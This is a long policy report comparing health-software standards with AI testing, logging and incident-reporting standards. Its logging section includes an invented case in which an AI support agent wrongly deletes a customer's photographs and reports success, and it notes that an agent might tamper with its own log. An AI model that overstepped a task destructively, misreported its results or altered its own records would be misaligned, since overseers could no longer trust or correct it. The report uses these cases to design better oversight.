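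An AI developer can fit a model to a test by accident. Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the web, which may include a published test and its answers. In *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, government AI institutes from nine countries and the EU warn that a model trained on a test's questions, or on others in the same format, may score higher than it would on unfamiliar ones. They suggest keeping the questions or answers private. Certification laboratories could have kept the drug codes they tested private too, but developers would then have known less about what to expect.

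### Procedure, content and pass mark

A test standard can set the procedure (how testers run the test and report the result), the content (the questions or tasks) and the pass mark (the minimum acceptable result). ONC's programme could set all three together because a drug has a correct code, and testers can check whether the software retrieves it.

*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) makes a similar division for AI, with layers for laws, standards, assessment procedures, tools and metrics, and certification. It has no separate layer for setting the pass mark, although somebody must decide what is acceptable before certifiers can check a system against established criteria.

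Procedure is the easiest part of an evaluation standard to agree on. Rival companies can promise to report how many attempts they gave a model without agreeing on how dangerous it is, and the promise doesn't keep anyone's product off the market. A high score does look less impressive once readers know the model had 50 attempts, but companies lose less from disclosing that than from accepting a test that a competitor's model does better on.

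A pass mark depends on what the system is for. The network's example is hiring software, where one employer may want to avoid missing strong candidates and another may mainly want to filter out weak ones. Suppose a program advances 95 of 100 strong candidates but also 60 of 100 weak ones. It would suit the first employer but be nearly useless to the second. A regulator would also have to consider the applicants, who have no say in either employer's choice.

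To set a pass mark for a test of dangerous capabilities, a regulator would need to know how much real harm a given score predicts. Even with good evidence, governments could disagree about how much risk to accept. They would also have to reconsider the pass mark whenever the questions changed, because a score of 60% on easy questions means something different from 60% on hard ones.

Insurers could give scores practical consequences without an official pass mark. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers use evaluation scores to help set prices for covering AI agents. An insurer can charge a little more for a slightly worse score, whereas a regulator usually has to allow a product or forbid it. Insurers would still need comparable tests, and their prices would reflect only losses someone could claim for.

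### One model, five scores

In a hypothetical test, a model gets 100 programming tasks. With a basic prompt it solves 40. It solves another eight when the tester explains the expected answer format, because the grader had marked some correct solutions wrong for their format. A tool that lets the model run its code and see the errors brings the total to 60.

The tester then allows five attempts at each task, which takes about five times as much computing. Suppose the model, with the tool, always solves 50 of the tasks, solves 20 half the time and never solves the other 30. On one attempt it will solve about 60. With five attempts, it will solve about 69 if one success is enough and about 51 if all five must succeed, because it has a 1 in 32 chance of failing an uncertain task five times in a row and the same chance of solving it five times in a row.

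| Setup | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Basic prompt, one attempt | 40 |
| Clearer prompt, one attempt | 48 |
| Clearer prompt and tool, one attempt | 60 |
| Clearer prompt and tool, at least one success in five | 69 |
| Clearer prompt and tool, five successes in five | 51 |

The model is the same in every row, so a law that required extra safeguards above a score of 65 would apply to it or not depending on how the developer ran the test.

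The most relevant row depends on how the model is used. A criminal who wants working code can keep trying and use whatever succeeds, so 69 is the most relevant figure for misuse. For a business that leaves the model to work unsupervised, 51 is more relevant. Most users will also use the model through an application with its own prompts and tools, so the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for testing whole systems too.

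Under the network's guidance, testers comparing models should therefore always grade answers in the same way, but they need to hold prompts and settings constant only for some purposes. To find out the most a model can do, they should look for the prompts that suit it best, because results from a poor prompt reveal little about its abilities. They should also record what they changed, why, and how the score responded. A standard could reasonably require that record for every test, even though it could not sensibly prescribe one setup for all of them.

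### Drafts and guidance in late 2026

ISO and IEC are writing a series on AI testing, ISO/IEC 42119. NIST is preparing "zero drafts", detailed texts that it will offer to standards bodies as a starting point. The table combines catalogue entries for four parts of the ISO/IEC series with NIST's account of its project, last updated on 30 July 2026.

| Document | Subject | Start of work | Latest recorded stage |
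|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Overview of AI testing | January 2022 (probably) | Published November 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 | Verification and validation | November 2022 | Second final draft awaiting approval, February 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Red teaming | April 2025 | Registered project |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Systems that generate text | By April 2026 | Registered project, working group draft ready |
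| NIST zero draft | Public documentation | March 2025 | First public draft, July 2026 |
| NIST zero draft | Testing and evaluation | March 2025 | Outline |

All four ISO/IEC documents are Technical Specifications, but this lighter format has not made them quick to produce. ISO (2025) lists Part 2 as published. The project apparently began under another number, since AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC NP TS 12831* describes a very similar one from January 2022. If so, Part 2 took 46 months. It adapts ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an existing series on software testing, and under it, testers choose their methods according to a system's risks.

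Work on Part 3 started on 10 November 2022, according to *ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3* from the German standards body, DIN. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3* shows that a final draft went back to the committee in October 2025. *ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3.2*, from Serbia's standards institute, ISS, records a second final draft in February 2026, 39 months after the project started.

Two newer parts deal more directly with today's models. Part 7 covers red teaming, in which testers act as adversaries and try to make a system misbehave. DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* dates it to 15 April 2025, and ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* lists it at the registration stage. Part 8 covers chatbots and similar systems that answer text prompts with text. Singapore presented it in April 2026, and ISO lists it as a registered project with a working-group draft.

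Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) says Part 8 will make test results more reproducible and comparable. The proposal, published in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, describes existing methods as fragmented and reports that model developers increasingly want a standard. But it rules out quantitative details such as a minimum number of prompts. One laboratory could therefore test a chatbot with 50 dangerous requests and another with 5,000, and both might comply with the standard, although the larger test would be far more informative.

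NIST's zero drafts are meant to shorten the early arguments in a committee. NIST collects suggestions, publishes an outline and then a draft, revises the draft and submits it to a standards body. The formal process begins only then, and the committee may still change the text. HL7 version 1 and FHIR both benefited from similar preparatory work.

The two drafts have progressed at different speeds. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) is a full draft that lists the information developers should or could publish about their models and datasets, and NIST says the next revision may be the last. NIST released an outline of the testing draft on 29 July 2025 (Akin Gump, *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing*, 2025), and a year later it was still an outline. The testing document will offer a general framework rather than specific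 test methods. This is only one pair of documents, but it fits the expectation that people can agree on disclosure sooner than on testing.

NIST has two other drafts for people who run tests. NIST AI 800-2, on benchmark evaluations, is one of the main sources for the network's guidance. The other, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), describes a four-stage method that an organisation can use to design an assessment for its own needs. NIST published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until October. It may help a hospital test a scheduling assistant, but two hospitals using it could end up with entirely different tests.

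The network was formed in November 2024. It first published a list of points of agreement and open questions, described in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. Its first full guidance document followed in July 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, the UK member. The institutes thus produced common guidance in about 20 months, less than half the time that Part 2 apparently took. They did not have to settle every objection from national standards bodies, and the guidance is voluntary.

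The guidance is also limited to tests that a computer can grade automatically, mostly tests of what a model can do. It leaves out red teaming, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of whether a model makes people better at a dangerous task. It also leaves out how to interpret results, which would include setting a pass mark.

No common reporting format is in general use, although proposals exist. The most specific is STREAM, a proposed standard for reports on chemical and biological tests. In *What information should AI evaluators share?* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada), the Canadian institute asks evaluators to publish enough for others to understand, trust and use their results. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for similar openness from outside evaluators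 who work inside AI companies. A regulator still couldn't load two companies' results into one database and expect the fields to match, as a hospital can with two FHIR observations.

### Eighteen months of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source software projects. A model receives a description of a real problem and changes the code, and automated tests check whether the change works. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after human reviewers removed unclear or unfair tasks from an older collection. It soon became a standard way to compare models.

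According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

These faults distort scores in opposite directions. Suppose that 10 of 100 tasks have tests that reject any ordinary correct solution. A perfect programmer who had never seen the tasks would score 90. A model that scored 95 would probably have learned some of the expected answers in training, yet it would rank above the perfect programmer. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore reflect memorized answers rather than skill.

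SWE-bench Verified was useful for about 18 months, half the 36 months that an ordinary ISO standard can take. If ISO had registered a standard naming the benchmark on the day it was released, a 36-month project would have ended in August 2027, a year and a half after OpenAI abandoned it.

Even a test that never leaks can become too easy. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own is doubling roughly every four months. If that continued for 36 months, the length would double nine times, to about 500 times what it was at the start. Few test designers could write a test at the start that would still separate good models from better ones at the end.

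One benchmark is not enough to show how long AI tests typically last. SWE-bench Verified was public and unusually popular, so developers had the opportunity and the incentive to do well on it. A private test with fresh questions might last longer. Replacing an AI test is expensive because experts have to write new tasks and check the grading, whereas a certification laboratory could have replaced 16 drug codes with another 16 at almost no cost.

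### Whether procedures can outlast benchmarks

Supporters of process standards can reply that this matters little if a standard never names a benchmark. In its guidance, the network asks testers to define what they are measuring, check whether leading models already score too close to the maximum, and compare automatic grading with human judgement on a sample of answers. These instructions made sense for SWE-bench Verified and will for its successors. The software testing series behind Part 2 first appeared in 2013 and has outlasted many of the programs tested with it.

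The health programme offers some support for this view. ONC set the certification criteria by regulation but could revise the test procedures and test data without changing the regulation.

However, procedures also go out of date. The July 2026 guidance mostly leaves out agents, which use tools and work through long tasks. Testers of agents have to settle further questions, such as how to isolate an agent from real systems and what software to put around the model. The AI Security Institute reports that the network was still discussing open problems with agents when it completed the document. Companies were already using agents widely by then, so the guidance was partly out of date when it was finished, even though it took only 20 months to agree on.

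More general procedures also last longer, but they do less to make results comparable. The advice to "use enough prompts for your purpose" may still be good in 2040. A rule such as "use at least 1,000 prompts and report every failure" would make it much easier to compare two models today, but it could soon become unsuitable for agents that take hours over a single task.

The eClinicalWorks case is another reason for caution. The programme had a published procedure and accredited testers, but if the allegations are true, the product passed because its developer knew what the test contained. A company could likewise follow every step of a process standard while using a benchmark that its model had already been trained on.

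The best arrangement is probably a stable procedure with a separate list of approved tests that a smaller body can change within weeks. The procedure would specify when to retire a test, and the body would keep some questions secret. This would require permanent staff, money for new tests and trust in whoever holds the questions. The body would also have considerable power over AI companies, which would give them good reason to argue about who controls it.

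### The milestones so far

The first standards for testing procedures have been published, but they are mainly general. Agarwal and Nene list earlier ISO/IEC documents on narrower subjects, including a 2022 specification for measuring how accurately a system sorts things into categories. ISO/IEC work on systems that generate text is only beginning. If Part 8 takes as long from Singapore's presentation as Part 2 apparently took in total, it will be published in February 2030. It could be published sooner because Singapore already has a national testing guide to build on.

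Requirements for evaluation procedure are already partly binding in the EU, where the duty to use standardised protocols has applied since August 2025. The EU's Code of Practice adds some detail to this duty. As the International Network notes, it requires evidence that evaluations measure what they should, that the results hold outside the test and that others can reproduce them. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* sets out practices, from design to documentation, that may help with each of these. None of this amounts to a common protocol, and companies' patchy reporting shows that routine use is still some way off.

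None of the ISO/IEC or NIST projects in the table aims to name the benchmarks that developers must use or the scores they must achieve. Companies can already seek outside assurance, however. In October 2026 BSI, the British standards body, launched schemes that cover the performance of large language models, according to *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026). Buyers of such assessments will need to ask which tests the assessor used and who decided what counts as a pass.

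## Logging: health record audit trails and AI system logs

Audit logs record what software did once people were relying on it. The US government alleged that eClinicalWorks had prepared its software for a known test and that the software's audit log was inaccurate. US law has required hospitals to record activity in their systems since 2005. By 2012 nearly all the hospitals in a federal survey did so, but their logs differed in content and many hospitals could delete them. The EU will require logging for high-risk AI from December 2027, and the draft standards supporting that requirement also let each company decide much of what its logs contain.

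### A legal duty without a format

HIPAA, the 1996 law that required standard billing formats, also called for rules on the security of health data. HHS proposed these rules in August 1998 and published the final version on 20 February 2003 (Federal Register, 2003). Most organisations had until 21 April 2005 to comply, more than eight and a half years after the law passed, and small health plans had an extra year.

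The rule requiring audit logs is one sentence long. HHS's *January 2017 cyber newsletter* (2017) explains that hospitals, insurers and their business partners must have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems containing electronic health information. The rule doesn't specify which actions to record or what details to keep about each one. One hospital might log every time someone opens a patient's chart, while another logs only changes to it. Both could argue that they comply, but the second couldn't tell from its logs whether an employee had been reading a neighbour's records.

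A separate provision requires regular log reviews. *OCR Puts Audit Controls on the Front Burner* (Hindmand, 2017) describes guidance and a settlement from early 2017 as signs that the office enforcing HIPAA considered audit controls essential. By then the duty had applied for almost twelve years.

The loose wording meant that a clinic with one computer and a hospital with hundreds of systems could both follow the rule, and that HHS did not have to rewrite it whenever the technology changed. But the wording also left standards bodies to make logs comparable.

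### From a list of contents to a shared record

In 2001, ASTM International, an American standards organisation, issued E2147, a specification for health care audit logs. It lists what a log should contain, such as the time, user, patient and type of action, but lets software makers choose the file format. Federal certification rules later adopted parts of it, so certified software had to record those items.

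The Internet Engineering Task Force then published a common format, RFC 3881, in September 2004, seven months before the HIPAA deadline. It defines a message that describes an event, who took part, where on the network they were, which system reported it and what data it affected.

IHE, the initiative behind the connectathons, used this format in a profile called Audit Trail and Node Authentication. Each system sends its audit messages to a central store. If a nurse looks up a patient in the record system, opens an X-ray in the image archive and prints a laboratory report, the three messages are in one place and have the same structure. Without the profile, an investigator may have to search three logs that identify the nurse in three different ways.

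FHIR's first trial version, in 2014, included a similar record, now called AuditEvent. Here is a shortened example of one that a hospital might store when a doctor opens a patient's chart:

```
{ "resourceType": "AuditEvent",
  "action": "R",
  "recorded": "2026-12-01T14:05:07Z",
  "outcome": "0",
  "agent": [ { "who": { "reference": "Practitioner/217" },
               "requestor": true } ],
  "source": { "observer": { "display": "Ward 3 record system" } },
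  "entity": [ { "what": { "reference": "Patient/555-44-4444" } } ] }
```

R stands for "read", and outcome 0 means the action succeeded. "Agent" is whoever acted, here the doctor, and "entity" is the data they acted on. The same structure could describe a program opening the chart. It would show what the program did and when, but not why.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 1996 | HIPAA becomes law |
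| August 1998 | HHS proposes the security rule |
| 2001 | ASTM lists the contents of an audit log |
| February 2003 | HHS issues the final rule |
| September 2004 | RFC 3881 defines a message format |
| April 2005 | The duty to keep logs begins |
| 2014 | FHIR's trial version includes an audit record |

The law never required any of these formats for HIPAA compliance. Certified software had to record certain facts, but suppliers could choose how to store them. Release 4 of FHIR made some parts of the standard final, but AuditEvent was not one of them.

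### What hospitals did with their logs

The best broad evidence on how hospitals used their logs comes from the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Not All Recommended Fraud Safeguards Have Been Implemented in Hospital EHR Technology* (2013). Between October 2012 and January 2013, the office sent an online questionnaire to 864 hospitals that had received Medicare payments for using certified record software. Its reported response rate of 95% matches 832 answers from the 877 hospitals on Medicare's list.

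| Hospitals reporting that | Share |
|---|---|
| Their log records every entry or access | 99% |
| Their log stays on at all times | 96% |
| They analyse log data | 95% |
| They analyse it monthly | 46% |
| They can delete the log | 44% |
| They can disable it | 33% |
| They can edit it | 11% |
| Their log records when a user disables it | 61% |

Most of these logs were evidently running, but a log that its owner can delete is poor evidence against the owner. Hospitals said they limited these powers to certain people, such as system administrators. That protects a log from a curious nurse but not from a manager who wants to hide fraudulent billing. The survey doesn't show how many hospitals could have switched off their logs unnoticed, because some of the 39% whose logs did not record being disabled may have had logs that nobody could disable.

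The answers are also self-reported, and some conflict with what suppliers said. A third of hospitals said users could disable the logs, but all four suppliers interviewed by the inspector general's office said users could not do so in their products. One supplier added that a programmer could still disable or delete a log.

The office also visited eight hospitals, which searched their logs for staff who had opened the record of a celebrity, a relative or a colleague. None of them analysed the logs to look for fraud. Hospitals in the survey said they struggled to analyse logs because they had too few staff and too little training, and sometimes could not interpret the data. An AI regulator would face the same problem if it received logs from dozens of companies but lacked the staff to study them.

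ONC agreed with the recommendation that logs should always be on, but pointed out that it had no authority over how hospitals used software after certification. It was also unsure how to test that a log is never off, since a laboratory can check that a log works on the day of the test but not that it will stay on afterward.

Hospitals may have improved since then. Certification criteria that applied from October 2013 required logs to be on by default and protected from alteration and deletion, although authorised users could still disable them. The survey also covered only early recipients of the payments, whose certified software had to include a log, so it is better evidence of what certified software could do than of how American hospitals in general behaved.

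### Why the logs were hard to compare

All the hospitals' logs recorded the date, time and user, and 96% recorded whether the user had created, edited or viewed data. But only 44% recorded how the user had entered the data, such as by typing or copying and pasting. This matters for fraud because a doctor can copy an old examination into the record of a new visit and bill for it again.

If two of these hospitals were picked at random, there would be a 49% chance that only one recorded the method of entry in its log (2 × 0.44 × 0.56). The survey doesn't give results by supplier, so the difference could come from the software or from how hospitals had set it up.

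Logs that record the same events can produce different measurements. Researchers use audit logs to study how long doctors spend on electronic records, which requires a rule for when a doctor has stopped working. If one supplier's system stops counting five seconds after the last click and another's waits 45 seconds, a doctor who clicks every 20 seconds for ten minutes would be credited with two and a half minutes of work in the first system and ten in the second. A common file format would not remove this difference, because the suppliers define working time differently.

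This group of hospitals thus routinely kept audit logs about 14 years after HHS proposed the duty and seven years after it became binding, but did not routinely use one hospital's logs alongside another's. Companies could similarly start keeping AI logs soon after the law requires them, but regulators might still wait many years before they could pool those logs.

### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 of the AI Act is more specific than the HIPAA sentence about why companies must keep logs, but for most systems it is no more specific about what the logs must contain. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially. They must also help the provider monitor the system after its sale and the customer monitor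 its operation.

The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as a program that compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. Such a system must record when each use began and ended, which database it searched, the input that led to a match and who checked the result. A police force could use these records to trace a wrongful arrest to an image and the officer who confirmed the match. The provider of software that ranks job applicants has to decide for itself what the log should contain.

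Other articles of the Act require companies to keep the logs they control for at least six months. An applicant who learns after a year that the software may have treated women unfairly could find the relevant logs no longer exist. Article 12 applies only to high-risk systems, so it does not usually cover an agent that tidies a company's files, even if the agent could do serious damage.

### Two drafts that fit together

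ISO/IEC 24970 describes how to build a logging system for any kind of AI, and prEN 18229-1 connects such a system to Article 12. Smith traces this division of labour to the Vienna Agreement, under which ISO and CEN have avoided duplicating each other's work since 1991. ISO/IEC 24970 has no legal effect on its own. Once the Commission has accepted prEN 18229-1, it can give companies the presumption of conformity.

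| | ISO/IEC 24970 | prEN 18229-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of work | 15 March 2024 | 20 March 2024 |
| Enquiry opened | November 2025 | 28 May 2026 |
| Main subject | Design of the logging system, triggers, contents, storage and access | Events relevant to Article 12, retention and documentation |
| Latest recorded stage | Final draft | Draft after public enquiry |

The draft international standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), groups the events that trigger a log entry into three kinds. Some come from ordinary operation, such as a user's request or a software error. Automated monitoring detects others, such as an attack or a gradual change in the model's behaviour. The rest come from human oversight, such as a recruiter overruling the software's ranking.

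The provider decides which events to record according to their risk, and must explain its criteria in the technical documentation. The documentation must also cover 12 other matters where they apply, including how the log data is structured and what the system does when the log runs out of memory. *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association VDE, adds that logs must contain times, component identifiers, details of errors and how the system handled them, and, where privacy permits, user identifiers.

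None of this sets a common file format. VDE notes that the standard imposes no fixed structure, and the data model in its annex is only an example. Two makers of hiring software could keep very different logs. One might record every rejection, while the other records only errors and manual corrections because it considers nothing else relevant. Both might comply if they justified their choices, but an authority could calculate rejection rates for men and women only from the first log.

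The draft reasonably allows this freedom because developers often don't know which events matter until people are using the system, and which ones matter can change. A fixed list written for chatbots in 2024 would have left out much of what investigators need to know about agents. But a better compromise would probably be to require a few fields for every event, since the time, actor, action and outcome are useful for almost any system, and leave the rest open, as FHIR does with its core and extensions.

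The European draft is stricter about the purpose of the records. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was functioning. The reconstruction must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The provider chooses a level of traceability based on the potential harm. If that harm is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until people can identify and attribute it, which could take much longer than six months for a discriminatory hiring decision.

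This draft depends on three other documents: ISO/IEC 24970, the quality management standard EN 18286 and the risk management draft prEN 18228. Only EN 18286 is finished. Providers need a risk assessment to decide which events to log, so publishing the logging standard before the risk management standard would leave providers with only part of the method.

### Whether either standard is out

ISO/IEC's standard for AI system logging appears not to have been published by early December 2026. StandICT.eu's catalogue entry for the standard, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, still described a final draft on 5 December, almost 33 months after registration. The German catalogue entry, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, already used the title "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" in mid-November but still listed the standard as a project. Publication may therefore be close. The committee had to clarify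 the standard's scope in October 2024, seven months after the project started (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024).

The enquiry on prEN 18229-1 was due to close on 27 July 2026, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The European Parliament still listed the standard as in development on 21 October. The draft's catalogue entry gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027. That is three or four months later than the pace of EN 18286 would suggest, and catalogue dates for JTC 21's work have often been too early. If the Commission again took three months to add the reference, companies would have about three months before the first duties begin in December 2027.

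### Reconstructing one action by an agent

Suppose a customer of an online storage company asks its AI support agent to delete some old backups. The agent calls a file-deletion tool, then reports that it has finished. The next day the customer finds that all their family photographs are gone too. The table lists what an investigator would want to know and whether a log of the conversation alone would contain it.

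| Field | Example | In a conversation-only log? |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 December 2026, 14:05:07 UTC | Yes |
| Customer's request | "Please delete my old backups" | Yes |
| Agent's reply | "Your old backups are gone" | Yes |
| Model version | Version 3.2 | No |
| Agent's instructions | Support instructions, version 41 | No |
| Tool and call number | delete_folder, call 8812 | No |
| Arguments (what the agent told the tool to do) | Delete folder /4471/ | No |
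| Result | 1,312 files deleted | No |
| Event that led to the call | Customer message 8809 | No |
| Account and permissions | support-bot, may delete any customer folder | No |
| Approval | None needed below 5 GB | No |

The conversation-only log has three of the eleven fields. Its only account of the deletion is the agent's reply, which suggests that everything went well. A reader can't tell from this log whether the agent deleted the photographs, since another program might have removed them overnight.

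The logged arguments show that the agent made the error. The backups were in /4471/backups/, but the agent told the tool to delete all of /4471/. If the log had shown the correct folder and the tool had still deleted 1,312 files, the fault would have been in the tool. The link to message 8809 shows which request led to the deletion, which matters if the agent was serving several customers at once. The last two fields show that the company had given the agent wide permissions and required no human approval for a deletion of this size, so the model's mistake was only part of the cause.

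The company could try to make up for missing fields by rerunning the same request on the same model. But language models can respond differently to the same input. If the model chose the wrong folder once in 200 attempts on average, 100 reruns would miss the error about 61% of the time (0.995^100). The company might then wrongly conclude that the agent was not at fault.

Even a full technical log may omit the part people played in a decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that current logs concentrate on inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors. It proposes also recording when authority passes between a person and the AI, when someone checks the work and who is responsible for the final decision. In hiring, for example, a log might show that a recruiter clicked "approve" but not whether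 they were supposed to review the ranking of candidates or just pass it on.

The paper illustrates its proposal with an invented hiring process and the case of *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which an airline's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about fares. These examples make the gap plausible but don't show how often such fields would change the outcome of an investigation. More detailed records of human checks would also let employers monitor their staff more closely, which may make people reluctant to keep such records.

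### Conventions for tracing agents

Software engineers already have common names for many of the technical fields in a log. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, provides shared formats for data about running software. It records a task as a "trace" made up of "spans", one for each step. Each span has a start time, an end time and the identifier of the step that led to it. Since 2024 the project has been developing conventions for generative AI, which add standard names for the model, agent, tool and individual tool call.

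In the storage example, one span would cover the agent's whole task, and two spans within it would record the request to the model and the deletion. An engineer could follow the links between them even if the model, the agent software and the file system came from different companies, as long as each system passed on the trace's identifier.

The 2025 versions of these conventions were still marked as in development. They made it optional to record the text of messages and the arguments of tool calls, which can contain sensitive data. A company that kept the default settings would know that delete_folder ran at 14:05 but not which folder it deleted. The conventions were designed mainly to help engineers find faults, and engineers can often work out why a system was slow without such details.

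OpenTelemetry could spread faster than a formal standard. Companies that build agents have their own reason to adopt it, because it helps them trace errors, just as hospitals adopted HL7 version 2 because it saved them money on interfaces. OpenTelemetry still lacks something like an IHE profile, which would specify the fields that ISO/IEC 24970 and Article 12 call for and make the important ones compulsory. Such a profile could be quick to write because most of the field names already exist, but companies would still have to agree on how to record approval and responsibility.

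### Privacy, volume and tampering

The most useful logs are often the most sensitive. To investigate the lost photographs, the company needs the customer's request and the file names, some of which might reveal an illness or a divorce. It can replace the customer's name with a code and keep the key elsewhere, but the content may still identify the customer. It can also keep the full text for only a few months and the technical fields for years. That limits the damage from a leak, but someone investigating an older case may be unable to tell what the customer asked for.

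Storage probably won't be the main limit on how much companies log. If a company ran 10,000 agents that each took 1,000 steps a day, and each step needed 20 kilobytes, it would produce 200 gigabytes of logs a day. A large company can afford to store that much, but not to have people read it all. At ten seconds a step, reviewing one day's records would take almost 28,000 hours, or about 3,500 people working eight hours each. Companies will have to rely on software to pick out suspicious events, so investigators will depend on what that software was designed to detect.

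Companies also cannot rely on a model's written reasoning to explain its actions, because the AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

Tampering is a greater danger with agents than it was with hospital software, because an agent with wide permissions may be able to change its own log. The simplest protection is to send each entry immediately to a separate system that the agent can't access, much as IHE's profile sends audit messages to a central store. Companies can also make changes detectable by storing in each entry a digital fingerprint of the previous entry. If someone later alters entry 500, it will no longer match the fingerprint stored in entry 501.

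Someone who controls the whole log can still recalculate every fingerprint after the change. To prevent this, the company could send the latest fingerprint to an outside party every hour, without revealing the log's contents. An altered log would then have to match a record held outside the company. This would protect existing entries but could not reveal an event that the system never recorded. An automatic entry every minute would at least expose any long period when the log was off. Many of the hospitals in the 2013 survey could not have shown such a gap.

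## Incident reports: drug side effects and AI failures

Logs usually stay inside the organisation that keeps them, so a regulator often learns of a failure only when somebody reports it. Drug companies have reported suspected side effects for decades, first on paper and later in an international electronic format called E2B. Work on the current version of that format began in 2003, and the United States did not require it until October 2026. AI developers already face legal deadlines for reporting serious incidents, some as short as 24 hours. But the laws define those incidents differently, and companies have no common form for reporting them.

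### A report about one patient

An individual case safety report describes what happened to one person who took a medicine. The report is valid if it has an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected medicine and a suspected side effect. Nobody has to prove that the medicine caused the effect.

Suppose a doctor tells a drug company about a 67-year-old woman who had a headache and then liver failure two weeks after starting a new pill. The company gives the case a unique number, so that regulators can recognise it if the hospital reports it too. It enters the dose and the batch, and codes both events with MedDRA, a shared medical dictionary that puts "liver failure" and "hepatic failure" under the same term. If the doctor suspects the pill but the company suspects the patient's drinking, the report can include both opinions.

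E2B defines these pieces of data and how computers exchange them. FDA's *Electronic Submission of Postmarketing Individual Case Safety Reports* (2026), a notice from the US drug regulator, lists several differences between the current version, R3, and the previous one, R2. One is that companies now judge seriousness for each event instead of for the whole case. Under R3, a company would report the woman's liver failure as serious and her headache as not serious, whereas under R2 it would have reported the whole case as serious.

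A program can convert an older R2 report to R3, but if the report has a single "serious" label for two events, there is no way to determine from it which event the label applied to. AI regulators who plan to standardise their early reports later will have the same problem with any detail that nobody recorded separately.

The format also covers cases where nobody was hurt. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA sets October deadline for new safety reporting format*, quotes guidance that lists overdoses, medication errors and use during pregnancy among the things a report can describe.

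### Decades of reports, four versions of the format

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and the industry, agreed on the first version of E2B in 1997. The table shows when Japan and the EU began to require R3, along with US dates from the FDA and AgencyIQ's *FDA updates set the stage for broader use of harmonized standards*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
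| July 1997 | ICH agrees the first version |
| January 1998 | FDA publishes it |
| November 2001 | FDA publishes the first revision, R1 |
| April 2002 | FDA publishes R2 |
| 2003 | Work on R3 begins |
| 2012 | ICH agrees R3 |
| February 2014 | FDA publishes its final guide to R3 |
| April 2019 | Japan requires R3 |
| June 2022 | The EU requires R3 |
| January 2024 | FDA begins to accept R3 |
| 1 October 2026 | FDA requires R3 |

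R3 took about 16 years from the start of work to its binding date in Japan, 19 in the EU and 23 in the United States. FDA had recommended that companies switch within about two years of January 2024, but in April 2026 it gave them another six months.

AgencyIQ says part of the delay arose because countries had different laws and the kinds of products and data kept changing. ICH also decided to stop designing its own electronic messages and work with ISO, HL7 and other standards bodies. The resulting message is based on HL7 version 3, which most American hospitals never adopted but which regulators could impose on drug companies. By then many companies had been using R2 for almost ten years and several regulators had built their own systems around it, so both had to pay to replace systems that worked.

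The long wait did little damage because R2 worked. Regulators were collecting reports before any version of E2B existed. British doctors have reported suspected side effects on yellow cards since 1964, after the thalidomide disaster, and FDA staff used to type paper reports into a database by hand. FDA did not issue a rule requiring electronic reports until June 2014. A company without E2B software can still enter cases one at a time in a web form, and the October deadline does not affect companies that do this.

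FDA needs an automated format because it receives roughly two million reports a year. An AI regulator that receives fifty a year could manage with a web form for a long time. The 23 years are therefore a poor estimate of how long regulators must wait for useful AI reports, but they do suggest how long it may take to replace a format once many companies have built software for it.

### Voluntary reports from hospitals

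Drug companies have to report side effects, but American hospitals can choose whether to share reports of falls, surgical mistakes and other harm to patients. A 2005 law created patient safety organisations, which collect such reports in confidence and look for patterns. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality then wrote standard definitions and forms for these reports, called the Common Formats, and published the first full version in 2009. The formats cover incidents that reached a patient, near misses and unsafe conditions.

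Ten years later, the HHS inspector general's office found that 59% of general hospitals in Medicare worked with a patient safety organisation. Fewer used the Common Formats, since a hospital can work with one of these organisations and still describe events in its own way. The national database built on the formats began publishing results only in 2019, 14 years after the law.

Many events are never reported. In 2012 the same office compared patients' records with hospitals' internal reporting systems and found that staff had reported only about 14% of the harm to Medicare patients. Staff had not thought of most of the missing events as reportable. A study published in 2025 found that hospitals had still failed to capture about half of the harm.

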